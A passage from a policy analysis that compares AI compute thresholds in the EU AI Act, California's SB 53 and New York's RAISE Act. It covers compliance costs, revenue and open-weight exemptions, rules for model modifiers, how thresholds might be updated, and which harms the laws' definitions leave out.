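| California, above 10^26, revenue of $500 million or less | A short public report on each new model, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | None in the Act |
| California, above 10^26, revenue over $500 million | All of these, plus a published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, regular reports to the state on risks from in-house use, an anonymous channel for staff | $1 million per violation |

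The Commission has been able to impose its fines since 2 August 2026. On that date it also gained the power to evaluate models and restrict access to them, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

In California, a smaller developer that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law, but the Act sets no fine for it. An employee can still sue the company for retaliating against a whistleblower. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of that amount.

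The American duties do not apply to most businesses that use AI. New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### Estimates of the cost

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, estimated the cost of compliance during the last weeks of the EU negotiations. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumes that the developer of a model trained with 10^24 operations needs five extra staff, at San Francisco salaries, to run internal evaluations for three months, or longer for larger models. Outside evaluators cost extra, and documentation and quality management add a flat €360,000.

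| Training compute | Internal evaluations | Outside evaluations | Total with documentation | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society called these costs negligible and recommended stricter rules for models trained with 10^24 operations or more. The percentages are small partly because The Future Society assumed that developers buy their chips. It counted about €192 million of hardware for a run of 10^25 operations, whereas Jack Clark estimated that renting chips for such a run would cost about $10 million. If we replace the hardware cost with Clark's figure and keep The Future Society's €41 million for labour, compliance comes to about 2 percent of the total, which is nearly five times the original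 share but still modest.

The estimate also concerns a draft from the European Parliament, not the final Act. The Future Society chose that draft as the most demanding version under consideration and treated the result as an upper bound. But it priced only evaluations, documentation and quality management. Protecting a model's parameters from theft or delaying its release could cost a good deal more.

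Will Rinehart, a critic of regulation at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, arrived at similar costs. He asked several language models to read New York's RAISE bill and estimate the work it would create. His *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At a hypothetical rate of $300 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $843,000. The models read a version of the bill that required outside audits, a requirement the legislature later removed.

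Rinehart thought the wide range showed that the law's costs were unpredictable. The range may only reflect guesswork, since none of the language models had a company's time sheets. AEI had used the same method on a reporting rule proposed by the US Commerce Department. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* reports estimates of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours, compared with an official estimate of 333. AEI concluded that officials tend to underestimate, although the 280-hour estimate was below the official figure.

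Two larger estimates often appear in this debate: €400,000 per system and 17 percent of development costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cite both. They apply to AI systems, the finished products that businesses build around a model. The 17 percent figure dates from 2021, two years before negotiators agreed on the compute threshold, so we can't use it to estimate the cost of crossing 10^25.

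California's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly for eight staff, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The money would come from the state's general budget. These figures are for the July 2025 version of the bill, and the final law assigned incident reports to a different agency. The committee did not estimate what developers would pay.

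### Revenue and training cost as conditions

California's legislature explained the revenue condition in the Act by saying it wanted to address serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The $500 million includes affiliates' revenue, so a large group can't avoid the heavier duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

New York first defined a large developer by compute, then switched to California's revenue condition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Illinois uses the same condition to decide which companies must pay for its yearly audit, as Latham & Watkins explain in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

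But a company with little revenue can also build a frontier model. Suppose two companies release identical models trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. One had $600 million in revenue last year, while the other had $40 million in revenue and several billion dollars from investors. In California, the first must publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. The second must publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, even though any ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen would be the same in both models.

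Revenue is weakly related to risk, because a company with more customers probably has more people trying to misuse its model. It is a much better guide to who can afford the duties. The Future Society's €1.41 million is about 0.3 percent of $500 million in revenue but 3.5 percent of $40 million, treating a euro as a dollar. Exempting the smaller company is therefore a judgment about fairness and competition. The exemption saves the company money but leaves the public with whatever risk the assessment would have reduced.

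The legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings. An earlier version of SB 53 went further, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. If the attorney general decided that developers with fewer resources might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office would have had to send the legislature a plan for managing that risk. But the office could not have imposed the heavier duties on those developers without a new law.

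SB 1047 based its threshold on a training cost of more than $100 million instead of on revenue. The choice between these measures can reverse which of two companies has the heavier duties.

| | Start-up | Established company |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Cost of the training run | $300 million | $60 million |
| Annual revenue | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Covered by SB 1047 | Yes | No |
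| Heavier duties under SB 53 | No | Yes |

Training cost is more closely tied to a model's capability than the company's revenue is, because it describes the model itself. But a company that finds a cheaper way to train an equally capable model could fall outside the law. Training cost is also harder to check than revenue, which is already in the company's accounts. A company that owns its chips has to decide what price to put on each hour of their use.

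A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would apply to developers that spent more than $5 million of compute on one model and more than $100 million on all their models over the previous 12 months. CSIS infers that the drafters were thinking of DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million but followed hundreds of experiments. The bill would cover a relatively cheap model from a laboratory that spends heavily on others, but not a university that trained a single model for $6 million. It was not close to final approval in mid-2026.

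The revenue condition may have made little difference so far. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The three came from OpenAI and xAI, and CSIS expected both companies to meet the revenue condition, so by that count it exempted no developer above 10^26. Crowell & Moring cites projections that more than 200 models will pass 10^26 by 2030. If they do, some will probably come from companies with much less revenue.

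### Open-weight developers

An open-weight developer publishes its model's parameters so that anyone can download and run the model. The EU requires less paperwork from some of these developers. If the licence lets everyone use, change and share the model freely, the developer does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for firms that build on the model. Such a developer also doesn't need an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. Wherever it is based, it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because a model's parameters reveal little about the data behind them.

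The provider also can't make money from the model. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a provider loses the exemption if it charges businesses, even if everyone else can use the model for free. It also loses the exemption if it collects users' personal data in return for access, unless the data serve only security purposes.

The exemption ends when a model enters the systemic-risk class. Suppose a non-profit releases one free model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and another with 1.1 × 10^25. It has only the copyright and training-data duties for the first model, but every duty in the EU rows of the table above for the second, unless it rebuts the presumption. A company that sells its models gains fewer new duties at the threshold because it already had to write the documentation. The EU's threshold has no revenue condition,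 so the non-profit's budget doesn't affect which duties it has. In California, the same non-profit could train a model with 10^27 operations and have only the lighter duties.

The case for ending the exemption is that openness doesn't make a dangerous model safer to release, since nobody can recall the copies. The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that free models support research, innovation and growth, and that publishing the parameters already provides transparency. Those benefits continue above 10^25, but the EU has decided that they no longer justify lighter treatment there. That decision is a judgment about how to weigh shared benefits against risks that are harder to control.

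### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many European businesses adapt existing models instead of training their own. A European Commission spokesperson said that firms making small changes "should not be unduly burdened", as The Stack reported in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore treat a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

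Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A third of that is 1.27 × 10^25. Suppose a legal publisher fine-tunes all 405 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of case law:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^10) = 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

The publisher has used about 1/500 of the compute at which it would count as a provider. To pass that threshold, it would need to train on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used.

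Now take an invented small model with 8 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens. Its original training took 2.4 × 10^23 operations.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the original compute | 1.27 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^22 |
| Extra training tokens needed to reach it | 5.2 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
| Threshold if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

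The last row uses a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. In both examples, a modifier that can't learn the original figure gets a stricter threshold, even if the original developer is keeping it secret.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same training data require more operations on a larger model, so a fixed one would put people who modify large models at a disadvantage. Oddly, though, a company could add 1.2 × 10^25 operations to Llama without passing the relative threshold, while a company that trained a new model with 1.1 × 10^25 would enter the systemic-risk class. One defence is that Meta, Llama's original provider, already has duties for the base model. But Meta would have had no chance to test the modified version.

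The reasoning training that produced DeepSeek's R1, a rival to OpenAI's o1, took about a quarter as much compute as training the base model. If a different company had done that reasoning training, it would have stayed under the one-third mark. The Commission could still have called that company a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the change in capabilities was large.

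If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, a modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and training data. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties, because the Commission thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such extensive retraining will change the risk. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the rule doesn't apply to developers who retrain their own models, since the Commission treats the result as the same model.

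The Commission admits that few modifications may currently pass the one-third threshold. It chose the figure because it expected that much extra training to change a model significantly, but the guidelines give no measurements to support a third over a quarter or a half. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high costs tempt companies to keep to the letter of the law while avoiding as many of its requirements as possible. The one-third rule makes this possible, because three firms could retrain a model one after another, each adding a quarter of the original compute, without any of them passing the threshold.

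### European developers

European governments worried in 2023 that rules for general-purpose models would hold back their own companies, and France and Germany later pushed for a higher compute threshold to ease burdens on local firms, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. The French company Mistral is the usual example. But The Future Society listed six private developers with models above 10^24 in December 2023, and none were European. The worry was mostly about European firms' future models. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months.

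Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued more broadly in a 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness that EU technology rules hamper innovation. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act that supporters promoted as simplification. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thought this language suggested that the EU had listened to Draghi, but called the changes more cosmetic than real. Raposo mainly objects to the Act's demands on high-risk AI systems, which are separate from the 10^25 threshold, so the paper lends little support to the claim that the threshold harms European model developers.

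The threshold applies to every company that offers a model in the EU, so American and Chinese competitors have the same duties there. A European company could still be worse off. It may depend more on European customers, while an American one can release a model at home first and wait to enter the EU. It may also have fewer sales to spread the fixed costs over.

Mistral, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Meta refused and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Mistral's decision suggests that it found the code acceptable, but companies that don't sign must still obey the law and may spend more doing so. The Future Society's estimated cost of about €1 million a model is unlikely to determine whether Mistral trains one. A long delay or uncertainty about the rules might, but the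 estimate includes neither.

### Incumbents and new entrants

Some critics fear that compliance costs protect the leading companies. The Future Society's figures give this worry some support. As training compute rises from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, the investment in a model rises about 33-fold, while the cost of compliance rises only 1.7-fold. The smaller model's developer therefore spends about 19 times as large a share of its investment on compliance.

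New entrants' costs may be higher than those figures. The Future Society assumed that every affected company already had a team of safety testers, and counted only the additional staff it would need. A new company would have to build that team. California's legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 turned much of their existing practice into law, so it probably added little work for them.

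CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where modest bills that resembled industry practice became law and stricter ones failed. OpenAI had advocated licences for powerful models, and Anthropic had proposed a framework for legislators. None of this proves that the companies wanted to keep out competitors. Anthropic's framework would have applied only to the largest developers, and three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, opposed SB 53. To find out whether thresholds discourage new entrants, researchers would have to compare how many companies reach the frontier with and without them. But California's law has been in force for less than a year, and very few companies can afford to train at that scale anyway.

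In the United States, the revenue condition addresses much of the worry about incumbents, but it reduces oversight of small companies. A legislature could instead apply the full duties to everyone and pay the smaller developers' costs. Based on The Future Society's estimate for 10^26, covering ten models from start-ups would cost taxpayers about €14 million. SB 53 contains a different kind of subsidy, a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute that would give more people access to computing power. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that the planning alone would cost $2.5 million, and that part of the Act takes effect only if the legislature provides the money.

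## Raising or lowering the number over time

A fixed compute threshold covers more companies each year. Chips get cheaper, so more developers can afford 10^25 operations, and the leading companies have tended to train larger models. Better training methods also let developers reach the same abilities with fewer operations, so some new models below the threshold are as capable as older ones above it. Lawmakers have to raise the number if they want to keep the law focused on the largest models, or lower it if they want to keep covering a certain level of ability.

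### Three years from 10^25

Suppose that 10^25 suited both aims when EU negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. Suppose also, for illustration, that each year the largest training runs use four times as much compute and a given ability needs a third as much. After three years, the two aims would need very different thresholds.

Following the largest models: 10^25 × 4^3 = 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP

Holding capability constant: 10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

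| Years after the deal | Following the largest models | Holding capability constant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 144 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1,728 |

By the third year, a new model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, about as many as DeepSeek's R1, is more than ten times above the capability-based threshold and 160 times below the one that tracks the largest models. If the law still uses 10^25, it serves neither aim well, because it covers models far behind the largest and leaves out new models that can do everything the leading models of 2023 could.

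The real rates are uncertain. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and fivefold growth would bring the higher threshold to 1.25 × 10^27. More recently, in November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, but a company's total spending doesn't show how large any one training run was. Sam McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations in a single run, which suggests that the old trend may overestimate the compute used in newer runs. A threshold of 6.4 × 10^26 would probably miss most of those models, including some that advanced the frontier.

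Estimates of efficiency gains vary too. The threefold rate matches the one MIRI cites for its treaty proposal. Patel and Han's experiments with small models found a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That rate would lower the threshold only to about 1.5 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues add that breakthroughs in training methods tend to come suddenly, so any steady yearly rate is a simplification.

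Lowering the number would also bring in old models. GPT-3.5 took between 10^24 and 10^25 operations to train, well above 3.7 × 10^23, but its developers used less efficient methods and it was weaker than the leading models of 2023. Erben and colleagues suggest that a lower threshold might need an extra condition, such as the date of development, to keep such models out, which would complicate the rule.

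### Which aim the AI Act serves

The Act's heavier duties are meant for models as capable as the most advanced ones, which Heim and Koessler take to mean the most advanced at any given time. They argue that if legislators had meant the leading models of a particular date, the Act would have named the date for legal certainty. On this reading, the threshold has to rise as the largest models grow.

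Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act leaves unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. It requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency." Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it lets more companies exceed the current number.

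Lawyers can argue about what the Act requires, but a legislature writing a new law would still have to choose an aim. Suppose one of the best models of 2023 could help a novice make a pathogen, and by 2026 many companies can build models that have the same ability but are nowhere near the frontier. Someone who wants the law to prevent that harm will want it to cover all of these models, while someone who mainly wants early warning of new dangers will prefer that the regulator spend its time on models at the frontier, because evaluators have already studied this ability. Erben and colleagues present this as an open question about the goals of the law, and measuring growth rates could not answer it.

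### Cheaper computing and accepted risk

Heim and Koessler distinguish between more efficient training and cheaper chips, which people often confuse. More efficient training makes a model trained with 10^25 operations more capable, while cheaper chips only make the same model less expensive to train, so they don't change the risk it poses.

Suppose 20 developers can afford a training run of 10^25 operations, then the price of computing halves and 60 can. If each trains one model, the regulator has three times as many models to check, and many of the new developers are start-ups or universities with little money for compliance. The legislature could raise the threshold until it again covers only 20 developers. But the 40 models no longer covered would be no safer than models of that size were before the price fell. Heim and Koessler accept that reducing burdens might justify a higher threshold,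 but point out that "regulators accept a higher level of risk for society" when they raise it for this reason.

The fall in the price of compute changes neither the chance that a model is dangerous nor the harm it could do. Under the earlier comparison of costs and harms, a model that was worth overseeing is still worth overseeing, unless the regulator is now so stretched that its checks prevent less harm. The case for raising the number therefore depends on the regulator's staffing, or on a judgment that small developers should not have to bear costs that large developers could.

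More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, because models can gain dangerous abilities with less compute. But it also lets many small developers train such models, and a lower threshold would burden all of them.

But the risk from a given level of capability can change over time. Heim and Koessler argue that gains in efficiency set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall, because society may adapt. For example, when a model that is good at finding flaws in old software is first released, attackers may be able to use it against thousands of companies. Two years later, software makers may have used similar models to find and repair most of those flaws, so a new model with the same ability can do less damage. The threshold could then fall more slowly than efficiency improves, stay where it is, or rise.

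Adaptation is far from certain. Better defences against a new pathogen may require vaccines, stockpiles and laboratory screening, which take years and public money. Attackers may also become more numerous or more willing to use AI, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge. Much of this is a question of fact, because researchers can test whether a particular defence works. It is a value judgment whether hospitals and software users should bear the cost of adapting so that developers can have lighter duties.

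Regulators also learn from the models they examine. Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to rise as people better understand which models are risky. Erben and colleagues would raise it if evaluations kept finding minimal risk. Heim and Koessler criticise Article 51(3) for mentioning neither this learning nor society's ability to cope.

### Fixed, reviewed and frontier-linked thresholds

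Lawmakers can set a fixed number, set one that someone reviews, or write a formula that adjusts it automatically. Each method gives companies different ways to influence which models the law covers.

A fixed number is the easiest to plan around. A company can design a model years ahead to finish just below it, or keep the same base model and improve it with methods that add little to the compute count. Erben and colleagues warn that thresholds would stop working if companies generally used such methods, though they saw no sign of this in 2025. The warning looks more serious now that OpenAI's loss data show that most of its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came after pre-training, although the data don't show how much compute the later stages used.

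A frontier-linked threshold might be set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and a rival's model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is covered. If the leading company then discloses a new run of 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and the rival's model is no longer covered. The same applies to any of the leader's own models between the old and new thresholds. The leader could disclose early to free its smaller models from the heavier duties, or delay disclosure to keep its rivals under them.

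Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the overall trend among frontier models instead, so that no single run has so much influence. Companies would still struggle to predict which duties would apply to a model by the time they finished it. Tying it to the frontier would also commit the law in advance to focusing on the largest models, regardless of what smaller ones learn to do.

Regular reviews let officials consider evidence that a formula would leave out. Erben and colleagues suggest a review twice a year. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it doubles between reviews, and the regulator would have to allow for that each time. Companies that know the review dates can plan around them. A company whose model is slightly above the current threshold might delay its release until after an expected increase, or publish only the results that support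 the change it wants. If a breakthrough came just after a review, the regulator could also take months to respond.

Erben and colleagues tentatively favour a permanent expert body that can reassess the threshold at any time. Its staff would build up knowledge that an occasional committee could not, but in a small office they would have less time to test models. Companies might also face new duties with little warning, and a developer could reveal an impressive model it did not plan to release, hoping to provoke a change that hurt its competitors. Erben and colleagues propose a minimum period between changes, except in emergencies. They also want the regulator to publish a non-binding forecast of future thresholds, because large training runs typically take two to six months.

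### How many models the thresholds would cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass different thresholds by the end of 2028. They first projected that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that developers would use 40 percent of it in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, to train models for public release. Finally, they divided this training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90 percent of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest.

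| Threshold | What the forecast counts | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | All models by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | All models by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | New models each year, 2025 to 2028 | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |

By these medians, raising the EU's threshold tenfold would only halve the number of models above it by 2028. The frontier-linked threshold keeps the number of models above it each year fairly stable, which would suit a regulator with a fixed budget. The number stays stable because the threshold excludes older and smaller models, regardless of their number or capabilities.

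The forecast doesn't show how many models would have legal duties. Kumar and Manning note that some models will be available only outside the EU, and that it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose. But companies that modify a model may take on duties of their own. The data also come from a list of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones.

The study by Erben and colleagues projects a much wider range, from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. A unit that could evaluate 12 models a year would need about two years for 25 models and 167 years for 2,007, so the projection is of little help in deciding how many people to hire.

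Sources disagree even on how many models are now above the threshold. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations. This count probably dates from 2025, since Kumar and Manning, also using Epoch AI's data, gave a figure of about 30 for April of that year. Yet CSIS counted only about 18 using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026. The number of models ever trained above a threshold can't fall, so the counts must differ in which models they include or in the estimates for particular models. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores. These estimates can be wrong, because an efficiently trained model may score as well as one that used far more compute.

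Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, but CSIS found only three in the May 2026 data. Companies may have passed 10^26 without disclosing it, or training runs may have grown more slowly than Epoch AI expected.

### The dispute over the EU's number

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) lets it do so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The article provides for changes "when necessary", which gives the Commission some discretion over when to make them.

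DeepSeek's release of R1 made it urgent to decide whether the threshold should change. In the spring of 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, for its article *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, that developers had probably trained large numbers of models above the threshold and that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He said that the threshold should change over time and that the Commission should add benchmarks and other indicators of capability, but did not say whether the number should go up or down. In Out-Law's view, an increase would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, and a decrease would reflect what DeepSeek had achieved.

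Industry wanted a higher threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, proposes raising it from 10^25 to 10^26, ideally before the duties began on 2 August 2025. It argues that 10^25 would cover less capable models than the law originally intended. The submission also asks the Commission to let companies use capability tests instead of the compute threshold, and to stop counting compute used to generate synthetic data. With both the higher threshold and the narrower count, a company could use considerably more compute before the heavier duties applied.

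Support for a higher threshold extended beyond the companies that would save money. On 10 July 2025, independent experts who had helped write the risk sections of the EU's code of practice called for one, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). They also called for a dramatic increase in the AI Office's staff and resources, so they were not asking for weak oversight. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that the code's chairs had publicly suggested 10^26. Erben and colleagues also recommended 10^26.

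A tenfold increase would soon be outdated. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, they grow tenfold in about 20 months. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore have been as high relative to the largest runs in August 2025, just as the duties began to apply, as the original threshold was at the time of the deal in December 2023. Keeping that relative position in December 2026 would require a threshold above 6 × 10^26, although the evidence from Anthropic suggests that this would be too high.

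That autumn, the German government proposed criteria for systemic risk that go beyond computing power, in a letter about the planned revision of EU digital law, according to Heise's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. Such criteria could cover an efficient model like R1 and leave out a large but weak one, which no single compute figure can do.

The European Commission gave the compute threshold priority over qualitative criteria. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported on an internal list from February 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) explains that the Commission had tentatively scheduled a delegated act on the threshold for that year but had moved further work on the criteria down the list. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cautions that the lower priority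 might not rule out adopting the criteria in 2026.

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 operations before developing its designation criteria further, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would no longer enter the class automatically. The Commission would have to designate it using the existing criteria. The change would reduce the burden on developers immediately, before the Commission had developed the means to catch capable models below the new threshold.

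In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, though experts and EU governments had urged one. The amendments to the AI Act adopted that summer postponed many duties for high-risk systems but left those for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review. The Commission therefore gained its enforcement powers in August with the threshold still at 10^25, and it does not appear to have changed it since. If it adopts a delegated act in the last weeks of December 2026, Parliament and the Council will still have time to object before the new figure takes effect.

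## Which harms the thresholds leave out

Raising or lowering a compute threshold changes which models a law covers, but not which harms their developers have to look for. Each law defines those harms separately, as "catastrophic risk" in California and New York and as "systemic risk" in the EU. A harm can therefore fall outside the law because the model that causes it is below the threshold, or because the definition excludes that kind of harm.

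### Deaths and dollars in California and New York

California's SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a catastrophic risk in the same terms. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

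- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Both laws exclude the risk from information that people could find elsewhere in a similar form. New York's law also doesn't count a fall in a company's share value as property damage, so an AI failure that cut a company's stock-market value by $5 billion would not reach the $1 billion figure through that loss alone.

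Earlier versions of both laws required more victims. An early version of California's SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100, according to a State Assembly analysis, and a later Assembly analysis gives the final figure as more than 50. New York's original bill required 100 or more, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law adopted California's definition. The lower threshold also covers attacks with 60 or 80 victims. No study could show that 60 deaths are a catastrophe and 40 are not, so either number is partly a value judgment.

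The single-incident condition probably excludes more harm than the $1 billion threshold for property damage does. If a biased model cost 2 million job applicants $1,000 each in lost wages, the total would be $2 billion, twice that threshold. But the loss would come from 2 million separate decisions rather than a single incident, lost wages are not obviously property, and the model would have done none of the three things on the list.

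Thresholds that cover sudden disasters but leave out slow harms are hard to justify if only the total loss matters. One defence is that a sudden disaster can overwhelm hospitals before anyone can respond, whereas a slow harm gives courts, journalists and legislators time to act. This defence is partly a factual claim, and it fails if nobody notices the slow harm. It also involves a judgment about whether one large disaster is worse than many small losses that add up to the same amount.

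The list of conduct also leaves out some sudden disasters. If hackers direct a model step by step through an attack that destroys $2 billion of equipment, humans have overseen it, so on a plain reading it is not a catastrophic risk unless the model also escapes someone's control. The same attack would count if the model carried it out unsupervised.

In both states, developers must report even a single injury if it results from a loss of control over a frontier model or from unauthorised access to its parameters. But these reports come after the harm, and a company's safety framework has to address only catastrophic risks.

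### Systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act has no figure for deaths or damage. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another of the outside studies for the Commission's research service, quotes the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the model to the products that other firms build on it.

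Many harms that are small for each person could fit this definition. In practice, much depends on the Code of Practice, the voluntary guide that companies can follow to comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Every company that signs must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
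- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

None of these has a minimum number of victims. For each one, the company must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached.

The company must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the company does this for each major decision, such as releasing a new model. It first lists possible risks, using examples in the Code that include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health and sexual images made without consent. It then checks whether each risk has certain essential characteristics, one of which is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, those of the most advanced models. A company could decide that discrimination fails this check, because much weaker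 models discriminate too.

The table applies the definitions to some invented cases, assuming that each model is large enough for the law to cover it.

| Harm | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone release a toxin that kills 60 people | Catastrophic risk | Mandatory risk |
| The same attack kills 40 people and does no other damage | Below the figures | Mandatory risk |
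| Hackers supervise a model through an attack that destroys $2 billion of equipment | Outside, because humans oversaw it | Mandatory risk |
| A chatbot contributes to 200 suicides in a year | Outside, because there was no single incident | Company must consider it but may rule it out |
| A model that ranks job applicants costs 2 million people $1,000 each | Outside, for the same reason | Company must consider it but may rule it out |
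| A model produces fake nude pictures of 100,000 people | Outside, for the same reason | Company must consider it but may rule it out |

### Four harms outside the definitions

Some of the excluded harms are already happening, while much of the concern about AI-assisted weapons is about the future. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, quoted in CDT's open letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), describes several harms from general-purpose AI as "already well established", including sexual images made without consent, biased outputs and violations of privacy. The description is good evidence that these harms exist, but it does not estimate how many people they affect.

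Discrimination in hiring or public services can affect many people without any of them knowing. A recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, warns that biased tools for assessing permit and licence applications can keep some groups from public services. A hiring tool might process 10 million applications a year, a fifth of them from one ethnic group. If bias led it to reject an extra 1 percent of that group's applications, it would wrongly reject 20,000 a year. An applicant who gets a standard rejection email has little reason to suspect the software.

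A hiring tool can be a small model with a single purpose. California's and New York's laws and the EU's rules for systemic-risk models cover only models with general abilities, so a specialised hiring tool would fall outside all three however much compute its developer used. If a company builds the tool on a frontier model, the underlying model is covered, but California's law still doesn't require that model's developer to test it for bias in hiring.

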